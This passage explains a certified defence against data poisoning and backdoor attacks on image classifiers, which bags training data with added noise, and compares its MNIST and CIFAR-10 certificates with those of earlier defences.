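For example, suppose the adversary alters 600 of 60,000 training images by a norm of 1 each, and the defence uses bags of 100 with σ = 0.5. A bag then contains one altered image on average. The table, calculated from the bound, gives the p_A that each divergence requires with two classes.

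| Method | Required p_A |
|---|---|
| Bags without noise | Impossible |
| Noisy bags, best Rényi order | 0.995 |
| Noisy bags, total variation | 0.982 |
| Noisy bags, best hockey-stick order | 0.962 |

Without noise, 63 percent of bags contain at least one altered image, which is enough to overturn any majority. The choice of divergence matters because each vote requires a trained network. With 1,000 networks, even a unanimous vote proves only that p_A is at least 0.993, which is too low for the Rényi bound to certify this case.

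The averaging step loses some exactness because it allows for a base classifier that can use information about which examples were in the bag. This information adds little if the noisy images are still easy to match to the originals. Rose and Oprea checked the loss against two earlier defences. Their bound reproduced the certificates for bags without noise and for BagFlip, which combines bags with discrete noise. They could not make the same check for bags with Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise, which they were the first to certify. They describe part of their bound for uniform noise as loose.

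In experiments, they trained 10,000 networks for each MNIST task and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 task. One task was to distinguish the digits 1 and 7 when a backdoor attack could change each poisoned image and the test image by a norm of 1. With 2 percent of the training set altered, their certified accuracy was above 45 percent. RAB, which adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set, gave no useful certificates beyond 0.5 percent. Its noise has to grow with √m because it keeps every altered example, while the noise in a bag only has to grow with √(mk/n), which is 1 instead of 24.5 in the example above.

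The advantage of adding noise to the bags disappears quickly as the changes grow. On MNIST with σ = 0.5, noise let the certificates cover many more altered examples when each could change by a norm of 1, but almost no more at a norm of 2, where a single altered image has a shift of 4 and the noise hardly hides it. Bags without noise were also more accurate when there was no attack. Label noise helped only in tasks with two classes. For the digits 1 and 7, strong noise on both images and labels extended the certificates to 3.5 percent of the training set.
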